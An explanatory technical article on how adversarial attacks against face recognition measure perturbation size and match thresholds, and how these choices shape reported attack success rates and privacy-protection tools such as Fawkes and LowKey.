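# Perturbation thresholds and reported success rates in adversarial attacks on face recognition

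## What is an imperceptible attack on face recognition?

An adversarial attack on face recognition is a deliberate change to the pixels of a face photograph that makes a recognition system misidentify the person in it. Researchers call the change (the altered image minus the original) a perturbation. They usually count an attack as imperceptible when the perturbation is smaller than a limit they chose beforehand, the perturbation threshold. The attack's success rate is the share of attempts that produce the wrong answer the attacker wanted. That rate also depends on a second threshold, the score at which the recognition system accepts two faces as the same person.

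### How a system matches two faces

The US National Academies' report *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) divides a recognition algorithm into three parts. A detector finds the face in the picture and may rotate, centre and resize it. A feature extractor, now a neural network, turns the resulting small image (112 × 112 pixels is a typical size) into a list of numbers. This list can be called a template or feature vector, but the attack literature mostly calls it an embedding. A comparator takes two embeddings and returns a single number for how similar the faces are. This score has to be graded because light, expression, head position and camera noise slightly change the embedding from one photograph of a face to the next.

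FaceNet, a Google model that attack researchers still use as a target, maps each photo of a face to a vector of 128 numbers with length 1 (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015). Each photo is therefore a point on a high-dimensional sphere. Training pulls photos of the same person together and pushes photos of different people apart. The squared distance between two points ranges from 0 for identical points to 4 for points on opposite sides of the sphere. The system decides whether two photos show the same person by comparing this distance with a fixed match threshold. A threshold of 1.1 correctly classifies all of the few example pairs shown in the paper.

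Write f for the network, x₁ and x₂ for two photos, D for the squared distance between their embeddings and δ for the match threshold. Then:

D(x₁, x₂) = ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖²

The system declares a match when D(x₁, x₂) < δ.

Many papers use cosine similarity instead of distance. For vectors of length 1, the distance D equals 2 − 2 × cosine, so a distance below 1.1 is equivalent to a cosine above 0.45. Cosine similarity is higher when two faces are more alike, but distance is lower, so a high match threshold is strict on the cosine scale and lax on the distance scale. It is therefore safer to call thresholds strict or lax than high or low, with a strict threshold being one that requires a close likeness.

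No single match threshold suits every model. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) computed the best threshold for each of 15 models on the same standard set of photo pairs for *RobFR*, a benchmark of attacks on face recognition. The thresholds ranged from 1.083 to 1.683 on the distance scale, which correspond to cosine similarities of about 0.46 and 0.16.

Systems use these comparisons for verification and identification. Verification is a one-to-one check of whether a new photo matches a specific known face. The US Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) gives unlocking a phone and checking an identity document as examples. Identification is a one-to-many search of a database for anyone who matches, often in an investigation. Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) says an operator can usually adjust how many top matches such a search returns and how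 similar a stored face must be to be returned. Grother, Micheals and Phillips showed in *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Performance Metrics* that verification is the special case of a watch-list search with one person on the list.

Yang and colleagues measure attacks on verification because it has a well-defined test protocol. Identification is more complicated, because the altered photo is ranked against every other face in the database, and it can be tested without a match threshold. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) describes how the developers of LowKey, an early tool for protecting one's own photos, tested it by checking whether the person's other photographs still came up first, or among the first fifty, in a search.

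### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

A dodging attack stops a face from matching its owner, while an impersonation attack makes it match a chosen other person. Some papers, including *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025), call dodging "obfuscation". The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra, 2020) rates dodging as easier than impersonation because any wrong answer will do.

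A successful impersonation is not always a successful dodge. One photo can meet the match threshold for two people, so an altered picture of Anna can match Beth and still match Anna. Parlayıcı and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhou and colleagues that found this in attacks on models the attacker cannot inspect.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model, including its architecture and weights, and can compute how each pixel affects the embedding. In a black-box attack, the attacker has none of this but can, for example, send the model many trial images and learn from its responses. *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal, 2021) allowed most of its attacks up to 10,000 such queries per photo.

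The other way is a transfer attack. The attacker computes the perturbation on substitute models and then uses it on the target. This often works because networks that do the same task tend to share weaknesses. *Adv-TGD* (2026) uses a typical set-up of three substitute models and a separate target model. Parlayıcı and colleagues attack each of four networks with perturbations computed on the other three, and average the four results.

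### The attack as an optimisation problem

Call the original photo x, the altered photo x′ and the reference photo that the system compares it with xʳ. Yang and colleagues write the two attacks as follows:

- Dodging: choose x′ to make D(x′, xʳ) as large as possible, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.
- Impersonation: choose x′ to make D(x′, xʳ) as small as possible, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

In dodging, xʳ shows the same person as x, and the attack pushes the embedding of x′ away from that of xʳ. In impersonation, xʳ shows the victim, and the attack pulls the embedding of x′ towards that of xʳ. The bars around x′ − x stand for the size of the perturbation, which has several competing measures, and ε is the perturbation threshold.

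The match threshold δ does not appear in either line. The attack moves the embedding as far as it can within the limit, and the result is compared with δ only afterwards to determine whether it moved far enough. The problem also contains no model of human eyesight. It accounts for visibility only through ε, a number that a person picked.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the simplest attack of this kind, calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel value would help the attack, then shifts the value by exactly ε in that direction. Its iterative forms take many smaller steps and, after each one, move any value that differs from the original by more than ε back to that limit.

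Vakhshiteh and colleagues fix the outcome, a wrong answer from the system, and look for the smallest perturbation that produces it, instead of fixing ε and asking how far the embedding moves. Yang and colleagues find this minimum for each photo by raising ε until the attack works, then narrowing the value down by binary search. The minimum depends on the attack as well as the photo, since a more effective attack may succeed with a smaller perturbation.

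Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues point out that some methods use all of ε on every photo while others stop as soon as the system gives the wrong answer, so two attacks with the same threshold can produce perturbations of quite different sizes.

### Two thresholds in one success rate

With N pairs of photos, the success rate is a simple count:

success rate(ε, δ) = (number of pairs for which some x′ found by the attack, with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, gets the wrong answer at match threshold δ) ÷ N

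For dodging, the wrong answer is D(x′, xʳ) ≥ δ. For impersonation it is D(x′, xʳ) < δ.

Suppose, as an invented example, that someone runs a dodging attack on five photos and records the smallest perturbation that works for each, in steps of the 0-to-255 brightness scale. The attacker has to push each face beyond the match threshold, so a looser threshold (a larger permitted distance) requires a larger perturbation.

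| Photo | Minimum perturbation at δ = 1.1 | Minimum perturbation at δ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 5 |
| D | 6 | 9 |
| E | 12 | 15 |
| Success rate at ε = 4 | 3 of 5 = 60% | 2 of 5 = 40% |
| Success rate at ε = 8 | 4 of 5 = 80% | 3 of 5 = 60% |

In the δ = 1.1 column, doubling ε raises the success rate from 60% to 80%, with no change to the attack or the model. Repeating the count for every value of ε gives a success curve, which can only rise or stay level as ε grows, because a perturbation that fits under a small limit also fits under a larger one. The table shows 60% twice, at ε = 4 with one match threshold and at ε = 8 with the other. If a paper reported only "60%", readers could not tell which settings produced it.

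An attack's success rate can depend heavily on the perturbation threshold. Parlayıcı and colleagues ran a standard transfer attack for dodging at six thresholds, the largest four times the smallest, and the success rate rose from 3.2% to 96.3%.

The match threshold can matter just as much. *Breaking High Confidence* (2026) reports on impersonation with generated faces, which has no pixel limit. Its baseline attack succeeded at most 0.60% of the time at a strict match threshold, but noticeably more often at moderate ones. Parlayıcı and colleagues observe that a match threshold that is too lax makes impersonation look easier than it is and dodging look harder.

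If the match threshold is lax, unaltered photos can count as successful attacks. *Adv-TGD* reports success rates of 0.80% to 13.60%, depending on the model and the set of photos, in a row labelled "Clean", which apparently covers photos that nobody had altered. These are ordinary false accepts, in which the system takes two different people for one person, and in the terms of the table above their minimum perturbation is zero. An attack that scores 20% where unaltered photos already score 13.60% has raised the rate by only 6.4 percentage points.

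Some published success rates are defined without a limit, ε, on how far the pixels may change. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) counts an attempt as successful if its cosine similarity to the victim exceeds the match threshold, and reports success rates of 54% against one model and 27% against another. The attack places a patch, a computed pattern, in the picture, and the formula doesn't limit the size of the pixel changes. This definition is suitable for a patch, but the 54% is not comparable with a rate for small perturbations spread over a whole photo, even though both are called "attack success rate".

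### Three meanings of "imperceptible"

Kilany and Mahfouz define the attack as adding a perturbation that the human eye cannot notice. Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues observe that most papers justify calling a perturbation imperceptible by citing a limit on its size. Testing whether people really fail to notice changes under that limit requires experiments with human viewers. Researchers must first decide what the viewers should fail to notice, and the literature uses "imperceptible" in at least three different senses.

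In the strictest sense, an attack is imperceptible if nobody can detect the change to the face photo. Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues tested for this by asking paid online workers whether a photo had been digitally altered.

In a weaker sense, an attack is imperceptible if the photo still looks natural. Vakhshiteh and colleagues distinguish this from the strict sense when they describe attack images as "imperceptible or perceptible but natural-looking". AMT-GAN, one of the methods that Parlayıcı and colleagues survey, hides its perturbation in makeup transferred onto the face. A viewer can see the makeup without suspecting an attack. The pixel changes may be large, so an image that looks natural could still exceed a perturbation threshold.

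In its weakest sense, "imperceptible" means that people can still tell who is in the photo. Vakhshiteh and colleagues illustrate attacks with altered faces that a human would still name correctly but the network gets wrong. A photo under heavy grain can meet this standard even though it looks unnatural and the change is obvious. A change that nobody can detect, however, leaves a natural photo natural and a recognisable face recognisable.

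The relevant meaning of "imperceptible" depends on the attacker. For an intruder trying to pass an automated border gate or a payment check, the main danger is detection by a guard or by software that screens for tampering. If nobody inspects the image, the attack may not need to be imperceptible. The generated faces in *Breaking High Confidence* do not look like their victims, yet some match them with higher scores than pairs of photos of the same person.

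In much of the recent work, the "attacker" is the person in the picture. Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image*, present FaceCloak, a system for people who post photos online and do not want strangers to scrape them and run face recognition on them. Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues give two reasons why such a person would want the change to be imperceptible. A recognition system might detect the tampering and alert its owner, which also worries intruders, and people want their photos to keep their quality. If quality is the only concern, a faint change that an expert could find may be acceptable, provided the picture still looks good and friends still recognise the face.

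## How is the size of a perturbation measured?

A digital colour photo stores three numbers for each pixel (red, green and blue), each usually from 0 to 255. One step on this scale is called a grey level. A face crop of 112 × 112 pixels holds 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 values, so a perturbation is a list of 37,632 differences. Setting a perturbation threshold requires reducing this list to a single number, and the common ways of doing so can give different answers about which of two perturbations is larger.

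### Three measures of pixel change

Write r for the perturbation x′ − x, rᵢ for the change to the i-th value and M for the number of values.

- L∞ norm: ‖r‖∞ = the largest |rᵢ|
- L2 norm: ‖r‖₂ = √(r₁² + r₂² + … + r_M²)
- RMSE (root mean square error): ‖r‖₂ ÷ √M

Suppose one attack shifts every value in a photo by 8 grey levels, while another shifts only one value in a hundred, by 80. Both perturbations have an RMSE of 8, and therefore the same L2 norm. The L∞ norm is 8 for the first attack and 80 for the second.

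RMSE appears in the face recognition literature under at least two other names. Li, Khalil and colleagues (2020), in *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks*, call it the noise level, σ, and give it in grey levels. Yang and colleagues use a "normalised L2 distance", which is the L2 norm divided by √d, where d is the number of values. This is identical to RMSE when d = M. They normalise because their models take images of different sizes, and a raw L2 norm grows with image size. Some of their L∞ results exceed 10, which is impossible if pixels run from 0 to 1, so their unit must also be the grey level, and a σ of 2 is the same amount of change as a normalised L2 of 2.

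None of these measures depends on where in the photo the changes fall. Shuffling the changes to random places would leave all three numbers the same, even if it turned a soft shadow into coarse grain.

RMSE depends on the area it is averaged over. Parlayıcı and colleagues compare MI-FGSM, an iterative form of FGSM with one limit for the whole photo, with their own attack, which gives each pixel its own limit and concentrates the change on the face. The aligned face crop covers 60.7% of the photo. For their attack, the mean squared change inside the crop is 1.60 times the mean over the whole photo, so the RMSE is √1.60 ≈ 1.26 times as large. For MI-FGSM, the two means are almost equal. Measuring a face-centred attack like this one over the whole photo therefore gives an RMSE about a fifth smaller than measuring it over the face crop alone.

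### Pixel range and resolution

For pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an L∞ limit of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8 grey levels. The RMSE under that limit is at most 8 grey levels, which it reaches if every value changes by the full amount. The L2 norm can reach 8/255 × √M, where M is the number of values in the image, so its maximum rises with image size.

The RMSE in grey levels equals the L2 norm divided by √M, times the number of grey levels in one unit of pixel value. That number is 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 127.5 if they run from −1 to 1, as they do inside many networks. The figures below are calculated from these rules, not taken from any paper.

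| Image size | Number of values | Largest L2 norm under an L∞ limit of 8/255 (pixels 0 to 1) | RMSE for an L2 norm of 12 (pixels 0 to 1) | RMSE for an L2 norm of 12 (pixels −1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 × 112 × 3 | 37,632 | 6.1 | 15.8 | 7.9 |
| 160 × 160 × 3 | 76,800 | 8.7 | 11.0 | 5.5 |
| 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 | 12.2 | 7.9 | 3.9 |

An L2 limit of 12 allows a typical change of between 4 and 16 grey levels, depending on the crop size and pixel range. Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues test limits from 10 to 50 but report neither. If they used 160 × 160 crops, the usual input for FaceNet, their limit of 12 allows a typical change of 11 grey levels if pixels run from 0 to 1, or 5.5 if they run from −1 to 1. The change an L∞ limit allows doesn't depend on resolution, but it still depends on the pixel range. A limit of 8/255 is only 4 grey levels if pixels run from −1 to 1.

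Rounding can also mislead readers, though less seriously. Attack software works with fractions of a grey level, while an ordinary image file stores only whole levels. For one of Yang and colleagues' models, the median minimum perturbation for impersonation has an L∞ norm of 0.77 grey levels. An 8-bit file cannot store a change that small, because its values differ by whole levels. Li and colleagues round during the attack, so their σ describes an image that can be saved. This σ can still fall below 1 because many values do not change.

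### Measures that use structure or network features

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local brightness and pattern instead of single values. Deb, Zhang and Jain (2019), in *AdvFaces*, give the formula for two images x and y as:

SSIM(x, y) = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂)] ÷ [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

Here μ is an image's mean brightness, σ² is its variance, and σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two images. This σ is unrelated to Li and colleagues' noise level. The constants c₁ and c₂, about 6.5 and 58.5 for 8-bit images, keep the fraction stable when the other terms are small. Identical images score 1. Software normally applies the formula to small windows and averages the results.

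The formula gives very different scores to pixel changes of the same size. Every change in the next table has an L∞ norm of 8 and an RMSE of 8. The scores are calculated from the formula for a window with a mean brightness of 128.

| Change of 8 grey levels | SSIM |
|---|---|
| The whole window becomes brighter by 8 | 0.998 |
| Random ±8 noise on smooth skin (standard deviation 10) | 0.80 |
| Random ±8 noise on hair (standard deviation 40) | 0.98 |

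SSIM barely changes when brightness shifts evenly across an image. Averaging over windows can also hide a strong change in one small area, and a greyscale version misses colour shifts that don't change brightness.

Structural dissimilarity (DSSIM) reverses the SSIM scale, so 0 means identical. The usual formula is (1 − SSIM) ÷ 2, but some programs use a different one. *Fawkes* (2020), which presents a tool for altering one's own photos before posting them, sets a DSSIM limit of 0.007, or an SSIM of 0.986 by the usual formula. The limit does not account for image resolution. *Oriole* (2021) applied the same limit to 54 photos of at least three million pixels each and reports clearly visible changes, including purple spots on a boy's face.

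Deb and colleagues prefer SSIM to the mean squared error and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) because, they argue, those two disregard perceptual differences. PSNR is RMSE on a logarithmic scale, 20 × log₁₀(255 ÷ RMSE), so a paper that reports both PSNR and RMSE gives the same measurement twice. Deb and colleagues give the example of an altered face with an SSIM of 0.96 and a PSNR of 32.02, which is equivalent to an RMSE of 6.4 grey levels.

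LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares the responses of a neural network to the two images. *LowKey* (2021) describes it as based on an L2 distance between the features of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. In outline:

LPIPS(x, x′) = sum over layers l of the average over positions of ‖wₗ ⊙ (gₗ(x) − gₗ(x′))‖²

Here gₗ denotes the scaled responses of layer l, and ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. The weights wₗ come from people's judgements of which images look more alike. A change that does not affect the chosen layers' responses adds nothing to the LPIPS value, however large it is in grey levels. The value also depends on which network supplies the features. LPIPS is not measured in grey levels, and no formula converts it into an L∞ or L2 limit.

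Parlayıcı and colleagues' two attacks show how much the measures can differ. The values in the RMSE column are calculated from their average PSNR, so they are approximate.

| Attack | L∞ limit (grey levels) | RMSE (grey levels) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 16 | 12.5 | 0.641 | 0.318 |
| Per-pixel limits | 26 at the peak | 9.9 | 0.890 | 0.112 |

By the L∞ norm, the attack with per-pixel limits is the larger one. By every other column it is the smaller. Part of the reason is that it makes large changes in few places, and part is texture: most of its squared change is smooth, while most of MI-FGSM's is fine grain. An attack of this kind also has two budgets. In a separate experiment, Parlayıcı and colleagues hold the mean limit at 16 grey levels, but the versions weighted towards the face reach 32 at the peak. "A budget of 16" would be a fair description of the mean and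 a misleading one of the L∞ norm. (Whether any of these measures follows human sight is a question for experiments with viewers.)

### Hard limits and penalties

FGSM and its iterative forms enforce a hard limit: no value in the finished image differs from the original by more than ε.

Other methods add a penalty to the quantity that the attack minimises. *Fawkes* states its aim as a hard limit, with the perceptual change below ρ = 0.007, but the software minimises

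distance to the target's features + λ × max(DSSIM − ρ, 0)

The penalty is zero up to ρ and then grows with the excess, at a rate set by λ. With a finite λ, the optimiser can exceed ρ whenever the gain in feature distance outweighs the penalty, so staying within 0.007 is strongly encouraged but not guaranteed. The size actually reached is therefore the figure to look for. *Fawkes* also gives an average L2 norm of 5.44 on 224 × 224 × 3 images, which is an RMSE of about 3.6 grey levels if pixels run from 0 to 1, or 1.8 if they run from −1 to 1.

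AdvFaces is further from a hard limit. It trains a network, G, that takes a face and produces a perturbation in one pass, and its training loss includes the average of

max(ε, ‖G(x)‖₂)

If the L2 norm of the perturbation is below ε, this term is a constant and has no effect on training. If the norm is above ε, the term equals the norm and pushes it down. But a separate term, with ten times the weight, rewards fooling the recognition model and can push the norm back up. Nothing clips the perturbation to ε after training. Deb and colleagues describe ε as a minimum for the norm, but the formula doesn't enforce that either, since a smaller perturbation gets the same penalty as one of exactly ε. ε is better read as the norm above which the loss penalizes further change.

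Deb and colleagues set ε to 3.0 for dodging and 8.0 for impersonation. They add the perturbation to images of 160 × 160 × 3 with pixels rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so these values correspond to an RMSE of about 2.8 and 7.4 grey levels. If the altered face with an RMSE of 6.4 is the same size, its perturbation has an L2 norm of about 6.9, which is more than twice the ε for dodging but below the ε for impersonation. The example is not labelled to show which attack produced it.

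Some attacks have no ε. Yang and colleagues' adaptation of the Carlini and Wagner attack for dodging minimises the squared L2 norm of the perturbation plus c × max(δ − D, 0), where D is the distance between the two faces and δ is the match threshold. The second term adds a penalty whenever D is below δ. *LowKey* also includes LPIPS among the terms it minimises. With such methods, researchers can apply a perturbation threshold only afterwards, by counting how many of the finished images fall below it.

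### What an attack may spend and what it does spend

Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues report the average L2 norm of the finished perturbations alongside ε to compare attacks that use all of ε with attacks that stop once they succeed. In their tests, NES and Bandits stop early, while Square uses all of ε on every photo.

| Limit ε | NES, average L2 | Bandits, average L2 | Square, average L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
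| 12 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 8.5 |
| 16 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 11.6 |
| 20 | 5.9 | 6.7 | 15.0 |

Raising ε from 12 to 20 increases the average perturbation by 76% for Square but only 26% for NES. Even at ε = 30, the NES average is 7.1, smaller than Square's at ε = 12. Comparing the two attacks at different ε may therefore be fairer than comparing them at the same ε. Square's averages are also below the limit set by ε, by at least a quarter.

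The limit ε affects NES even though the attack stops at success. This is partly because Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues make each step a fixed fraction of ε, so a larger limit means longer steps and probably more overshoot. A larger limit also lets the attack succeed on photos that need a larger change. In a fourth attack, SimBA, the number of queries controls how much the image can change, and ε does not directly bound the norm.

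Li and colleagues set no perturbation budget during the attack. Their program adds small changes until the recognition system outputs the victim's identity, then records the noise level, σ. The success rate at a given noise level is the share of targets whose recorded σ is at or below that level. Because the threshold is applied after the attack has finished, a reader can change it without running the attack again.

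### The clean photo as a source of error

Every measure in this section compares the altered image with a clean original, which a researcher who has only the published files may have to reconstruct. Parlayıcı and colleagues had to do this with their own data because they had generated altered photos at 256 × 256 pixels from source photos of 1024 × 1024. To measure the perturbation, they had to shrink the sources again. Programs shrink images with different interpolation filters, which are rules for blending neighbouring pixels into one. The attack's limit was 16/255, so with the correct filter, the largest difference between a shrunken source and its altered photo had to be 16.

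| Filter used to shrink the clean photos | Largest measured change (grey levels) | Altered images over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 16.00 | 0 of 600 |
| Bicubic | 53.0 | 598 of 600 |
| Lanczos | 71.0 | 600 of 600 |
| Nearest neighbour | 177.0 | 600 of 600 |

Every row uses the same altered files. With the wrong filter, the measurement includes the difference between two ways of shrinking a photo as part of the attack. The L∞ norm is especially sensitive to this because a single pixel on a sharp edge can determine its value. Parlayıcı and colleagues found the mistake only after running a set of measurements with the wrong filter, and they could identify the right one because the attack had a hard limit to check against. If the attack had used a penalty instead of a hard limit, they might have accepted 53 as the true size.

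### What a paper must state about its ε

The necessary details depend on the measure.

| Measure | Details needed to interpret a limit |
|---|---|
| L∞ | Pixel range; whether the limit is the same for every pixel |
| L2 | Pixel range; width, height and number of colour channels |
| RMSE | Pixel range; whether the average covers the whole photo or the face crop |
| SSIM or DSSIM | Exact formula; window size; colour or greyscale; image resolution |
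| LPIPS | Network and version; image resolution |

Whatever the measure, a paper must also state whether ε is a hard limit or part of a penalty, whether the attack stops once it succeeds, and the average size of the finished perturbations. If the images were resized, it must name the filter and say at what stage the perturbation was measured. A complete statement can be short, as in this invented example: "L∞ limit of 8 on a 0-to-255 scale, clipped at every step, full budget, 112 × 112 aligned crops saved as 8-bit files, mean RMSE 6.3." If a paper releases each altered image with the exact clean image it came from, readers can compute any of the other measures.

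## Where do the threshold values come from?

Limiting how much an attack can change pixels requires choosing a value for ε. This value strongly affects the success rate, but several face recognition papers state it without giving a reason.

Two papers in the table below use thresholds for purposes other than presenting a new pixel attack. Wang, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations*, train software to spot altered faces, so they need altered faces of a chosen strength. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible*, present a photo-protection tool called PerceptFace and argue that older tools no longer work. They test several older tools, including OPOM, which computes a single perturbation for all photos of one person. L∞ limits in the table are in grey levels.

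| Source and year | Where the value applies | Threshold | Reason given with it | RMSE (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deb and colleagues, 2019 | Dodging | L2 norm of 3.0 | Balance of success and SSIM | 2.8, where the penalty starts |
| Deb and colleagues, 2019 | Impersonation | L2 norm of 8.0 | Balance of success and SSIM | 7.4, where the penalty starts |
| Li and colleagues, 2020 | Impersonation | RMSE of 2 | Noise is easy to see above it | 2 |
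| Yang and colleagues, 2020 | Black-box tests | L∞ of 8 | None | Up to 8 |
| Yang and colleagues, 2020 | Black-box tests | Normalised L2 of 4 | None | Up to 4 |
| Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2023 | Training and testing a detector | L∞ of 5 | Weaker attacks rarely succeed | Up to 5 |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Test of OPOM | 8, norm not stated | OPOM's own paper recommends it | Up to 8, if the norm is L∞ |
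| Parlayıcı and colleagues, 2026 | MI-FGSM baseline | L∞ of 16 | None | About 12.5 in practice |
| Parlayıcı and colleagues, 2026 | Attack with per-pixel limits | L∞ of 26 at the peak | Attack reused unchanged from earlier work | About 9.9 in practice |

Some of these values come from earlier papers, some from trial runs, and one from the researchers' own visual judgment, but none comes from a study of what viewers notice.

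### Values carried over from earlier work

Testing OPOM at the strength its developers recommend is fair, but it doesn't explain why that strength is 8. Any reason for the value would be in the earlier paper.

The 8 in Yang and colleagues' benchmark is harder to trace. Their white-box tests search for the minimum perturbation, but their black-box tests use a fixed ε. They cite the greater difficulty of black-box attacks to justify more attack steps (100 instead of 20), but not to justify a particular ε. They also use 8/255 to train more robust face models with PGD-AT and TRADES, which they adapted from work on object classification. FGSM and its iterative forms also came from that field. Most likely, the 8 was carried over from object classification with these methods, and the 16 in the MI-FGSM baseline probably was too, but neither paper confirms this.

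Such copying was common in the wider field. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 of them, each with more than 100 citations, measured perturbations with pixel norms such as L∞ and L2. About half of the 27 used a norm because other papers had. Another 20% assumed, without evidence, that norms match human perception, and the rest gave no justification. Sen and colleagues also relied on earlier papers when they generated attack images for their own experiment, setting each attack's parameters as its original paper suggested.

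Their count covers only reasons for choosing a type of measure, so a paper could argue well for L∞ and still give no reason for setting the threshold at 8. The count is also from 2019 and concerns attacks on image classifiers, so we can't use it to estimate what share of recent face papers inherited their ε.

More recent evidence suggests that researchers also copy the match threshold, the other threshold used to calculate a success rate. Parlayıcı and colleagues examined 13 methods for protecting face photos, published between 2021 and 2026, and found that ten were evaluated using the same four match thresholds. The earliest copy they could date is from 2021. Seven later code bases repeat the values to six decimal places, and no paper in the chain explains where the values came from.

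### Values judged by eye

Li and colleagues use a σ of 2 as a guide to reading their results, not as a limit on the attack. They show one attacker's face at a series of noise levels and remark that the noisy pixels are easy to identify when σ is above 2. The closest examples on either side have a σ of 1.54 and 2.07. They point out patterns on the forehead, left cheek and nose at 2.72.

This is weak evidence for a general threshold, and 2 could be either too strict or too lax. People who made the noise know where to look for it, so 2 would be too strict for an ordinary viewer. It would be too lax if the small picture in a paper hid noise that would be visible on a full screen. One face also cannot represent the range of skin tones, lighting and cameras in a test set.

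In AdvFaces, Deb and colleagues call an original face and an altered one perceptually similar at an RMSE of 6.4, more than three times the level at which Li and colleagues find noise easy to see. These judgements do not strictly contradict each other, because two pictures can look similar even when one has visible noise, and the AdvFaces attack concentrates its changes on the eyebrows, eyes and nose, where there is already a lot of detail. But a threshold based on "looks similar" would be much larger than one based on "no visible noise", even though both teams describe their subject as imperceptible attacks.

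### Values tuned on results

Deb and colleagues treat ε as a setting that the attacker should be able to adjust. Raising it makes more attacks succeed but lowers the SSIM. They plot this trade-off for impersonation and choose 8.0, which gives an average SSIM of 0.92, compared with 0.95 for dodging at 3.0. The trade-off alone doesn't determine this value, because someone still has to decide how much image quality to give up for a higher success rate.

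Researchers also tune the baseline attacks they compare a new method against. For their FGSM baseline, Deb and colleagues started from existing code with an ε of 0.01 and raised it to 0.08 to make the attack more effective. If pixels run from 0 to 1, that is a change from about 2.6 to 20 grey levels (half those values if they run from −1 to 1). The baseline's average SSIM for dodging was then 0.25, compared with 0.95 for AdvFaces. Some of that gap must come from the eightfold increase in ε, so the comparison is weaker evidence about FGSM as a method than it appears.

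Wang, Xian and colleagues approach the choice from the defender's side. Their question is how weak an attack their detector should learn from, and image quality does not enter into it. They trained simple detectors on FGSM faces of different strengths and tested each one on the others:

| Training ε | Caught at ε = 10 | Caught at ε = 5 | Caught at ε = 3 | Caught at ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 66.2% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
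| 5 | 100% | 99.7% | 54.3% | 9.2% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 100% | 95.2% | 86.8% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A detector trained on weak attacks usually catches stronger ones, but training breaks down when ε is too small. On these figures, 3 looks like a better choice than 5. Wang, Xian and colleagues chose 5 because weaker attacks succeed too rarely to matter, and they put the success rate below 1% even at 5. In white-box tests by Yang and colleagues, however, FGSM fooled undefended models on half of the photos with a limit under 3. The set-ups differ, so both figures may be correct, but whether a perturbation is too weak to matter evidently depends on the attack and the system.

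A user study would give a threshold a firmer basis. Researchers could increase the perturbation step by step, record when each viewer first notices it, and set ε at a level that only a small share of viewers detect. Sen and colleagues collected this kind of data for pictures of a panda, a macaw and a cat.

### Attacks with no pixel limit

Many recent attacks have no ε. Most of the 13 methods that Parlayıcı and colleagues examined add makeup, as AMT-GAN does, or produce the altered face with a generative model, a network that creates images. CLIP2Protect takes a text prompt and searches the generator's internal codes for a suitable face. DiffAM alters the face with a diffusion model, which builds an image by removing noise in stages.

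A pixel limit would rule out most of what these methods do. An attack cannot add lipstick to a photo if no pixel value may change by more than 8 grey levels. A generative model may also redraw the whole picture and shift an edge by one pixel. Where dark hair (value 30) meets skin (value 180), that shift changes some values by 150 without making the picture look wrong. Li and colleagues similarly note that attacks that bend the shape of a face can produce large pixel norms even though the result looks realistic.

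The result does not always look realistic, however. When Li and colleagues adapted one face-bending attack for impersonation, it deformed the faces so visibly that they left it out of their measurements. Its successor, designed to look more natural, failed in all four of their trials. Researchers who drop the pixel limit therefore need another way to rule out obvious changes.

Some attacks control the size of the perturbation through a weighted penalty in the training loss. *AdvFaceGAN* (Huang et al., 2025) trains a network with a perturbation penalty, an SSIM penalty, and terms that reward matching the intended identities. Like the AdvFaces penalty, these penalties don't fix the final size of the change, so readers must judge it from the finished images or their quality scores.

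Researchers usually report those scores as averages, with no cut-off. A badly distorted face therefore still counts as a success if it fools the system, even when the paper reports an average SSIM, whereas under a pixel limit an attack fails on any photo that needs too large a change. Readers can apply their own cut-off only if the researchers publish the quality score and outcome for every photo.

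PerceptFace moves the limit from the picture to the identity. Where a pixel attack changes the identity as much as it can within ε, Wang, Zhang and colleagues swap the goal and the limit:

- Choose x′ to make S(x′, x) as large as possible, subject to cos(f(x′), f(x)) < τ.

S measures how similar two faces look, f gives the embedding, and τ is the highest identity similarity allowed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue that an attack should guarantee privacy first, whereas the pixel attack guarantees only the photo's appearance. They also think photo sharing doesn't require the noise to be nearly invisible, since friends recognise people partly from their hair, clothes and build.

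Someone still has to choose τ, but the match threshold of the system that the user wants to avoid is a more natural reference point than any available for ε. A photo that scores below τ on one network may still score above the match threshold of another. The formula also sets no minimum for S, so it does not guarantee that the photo will look right.

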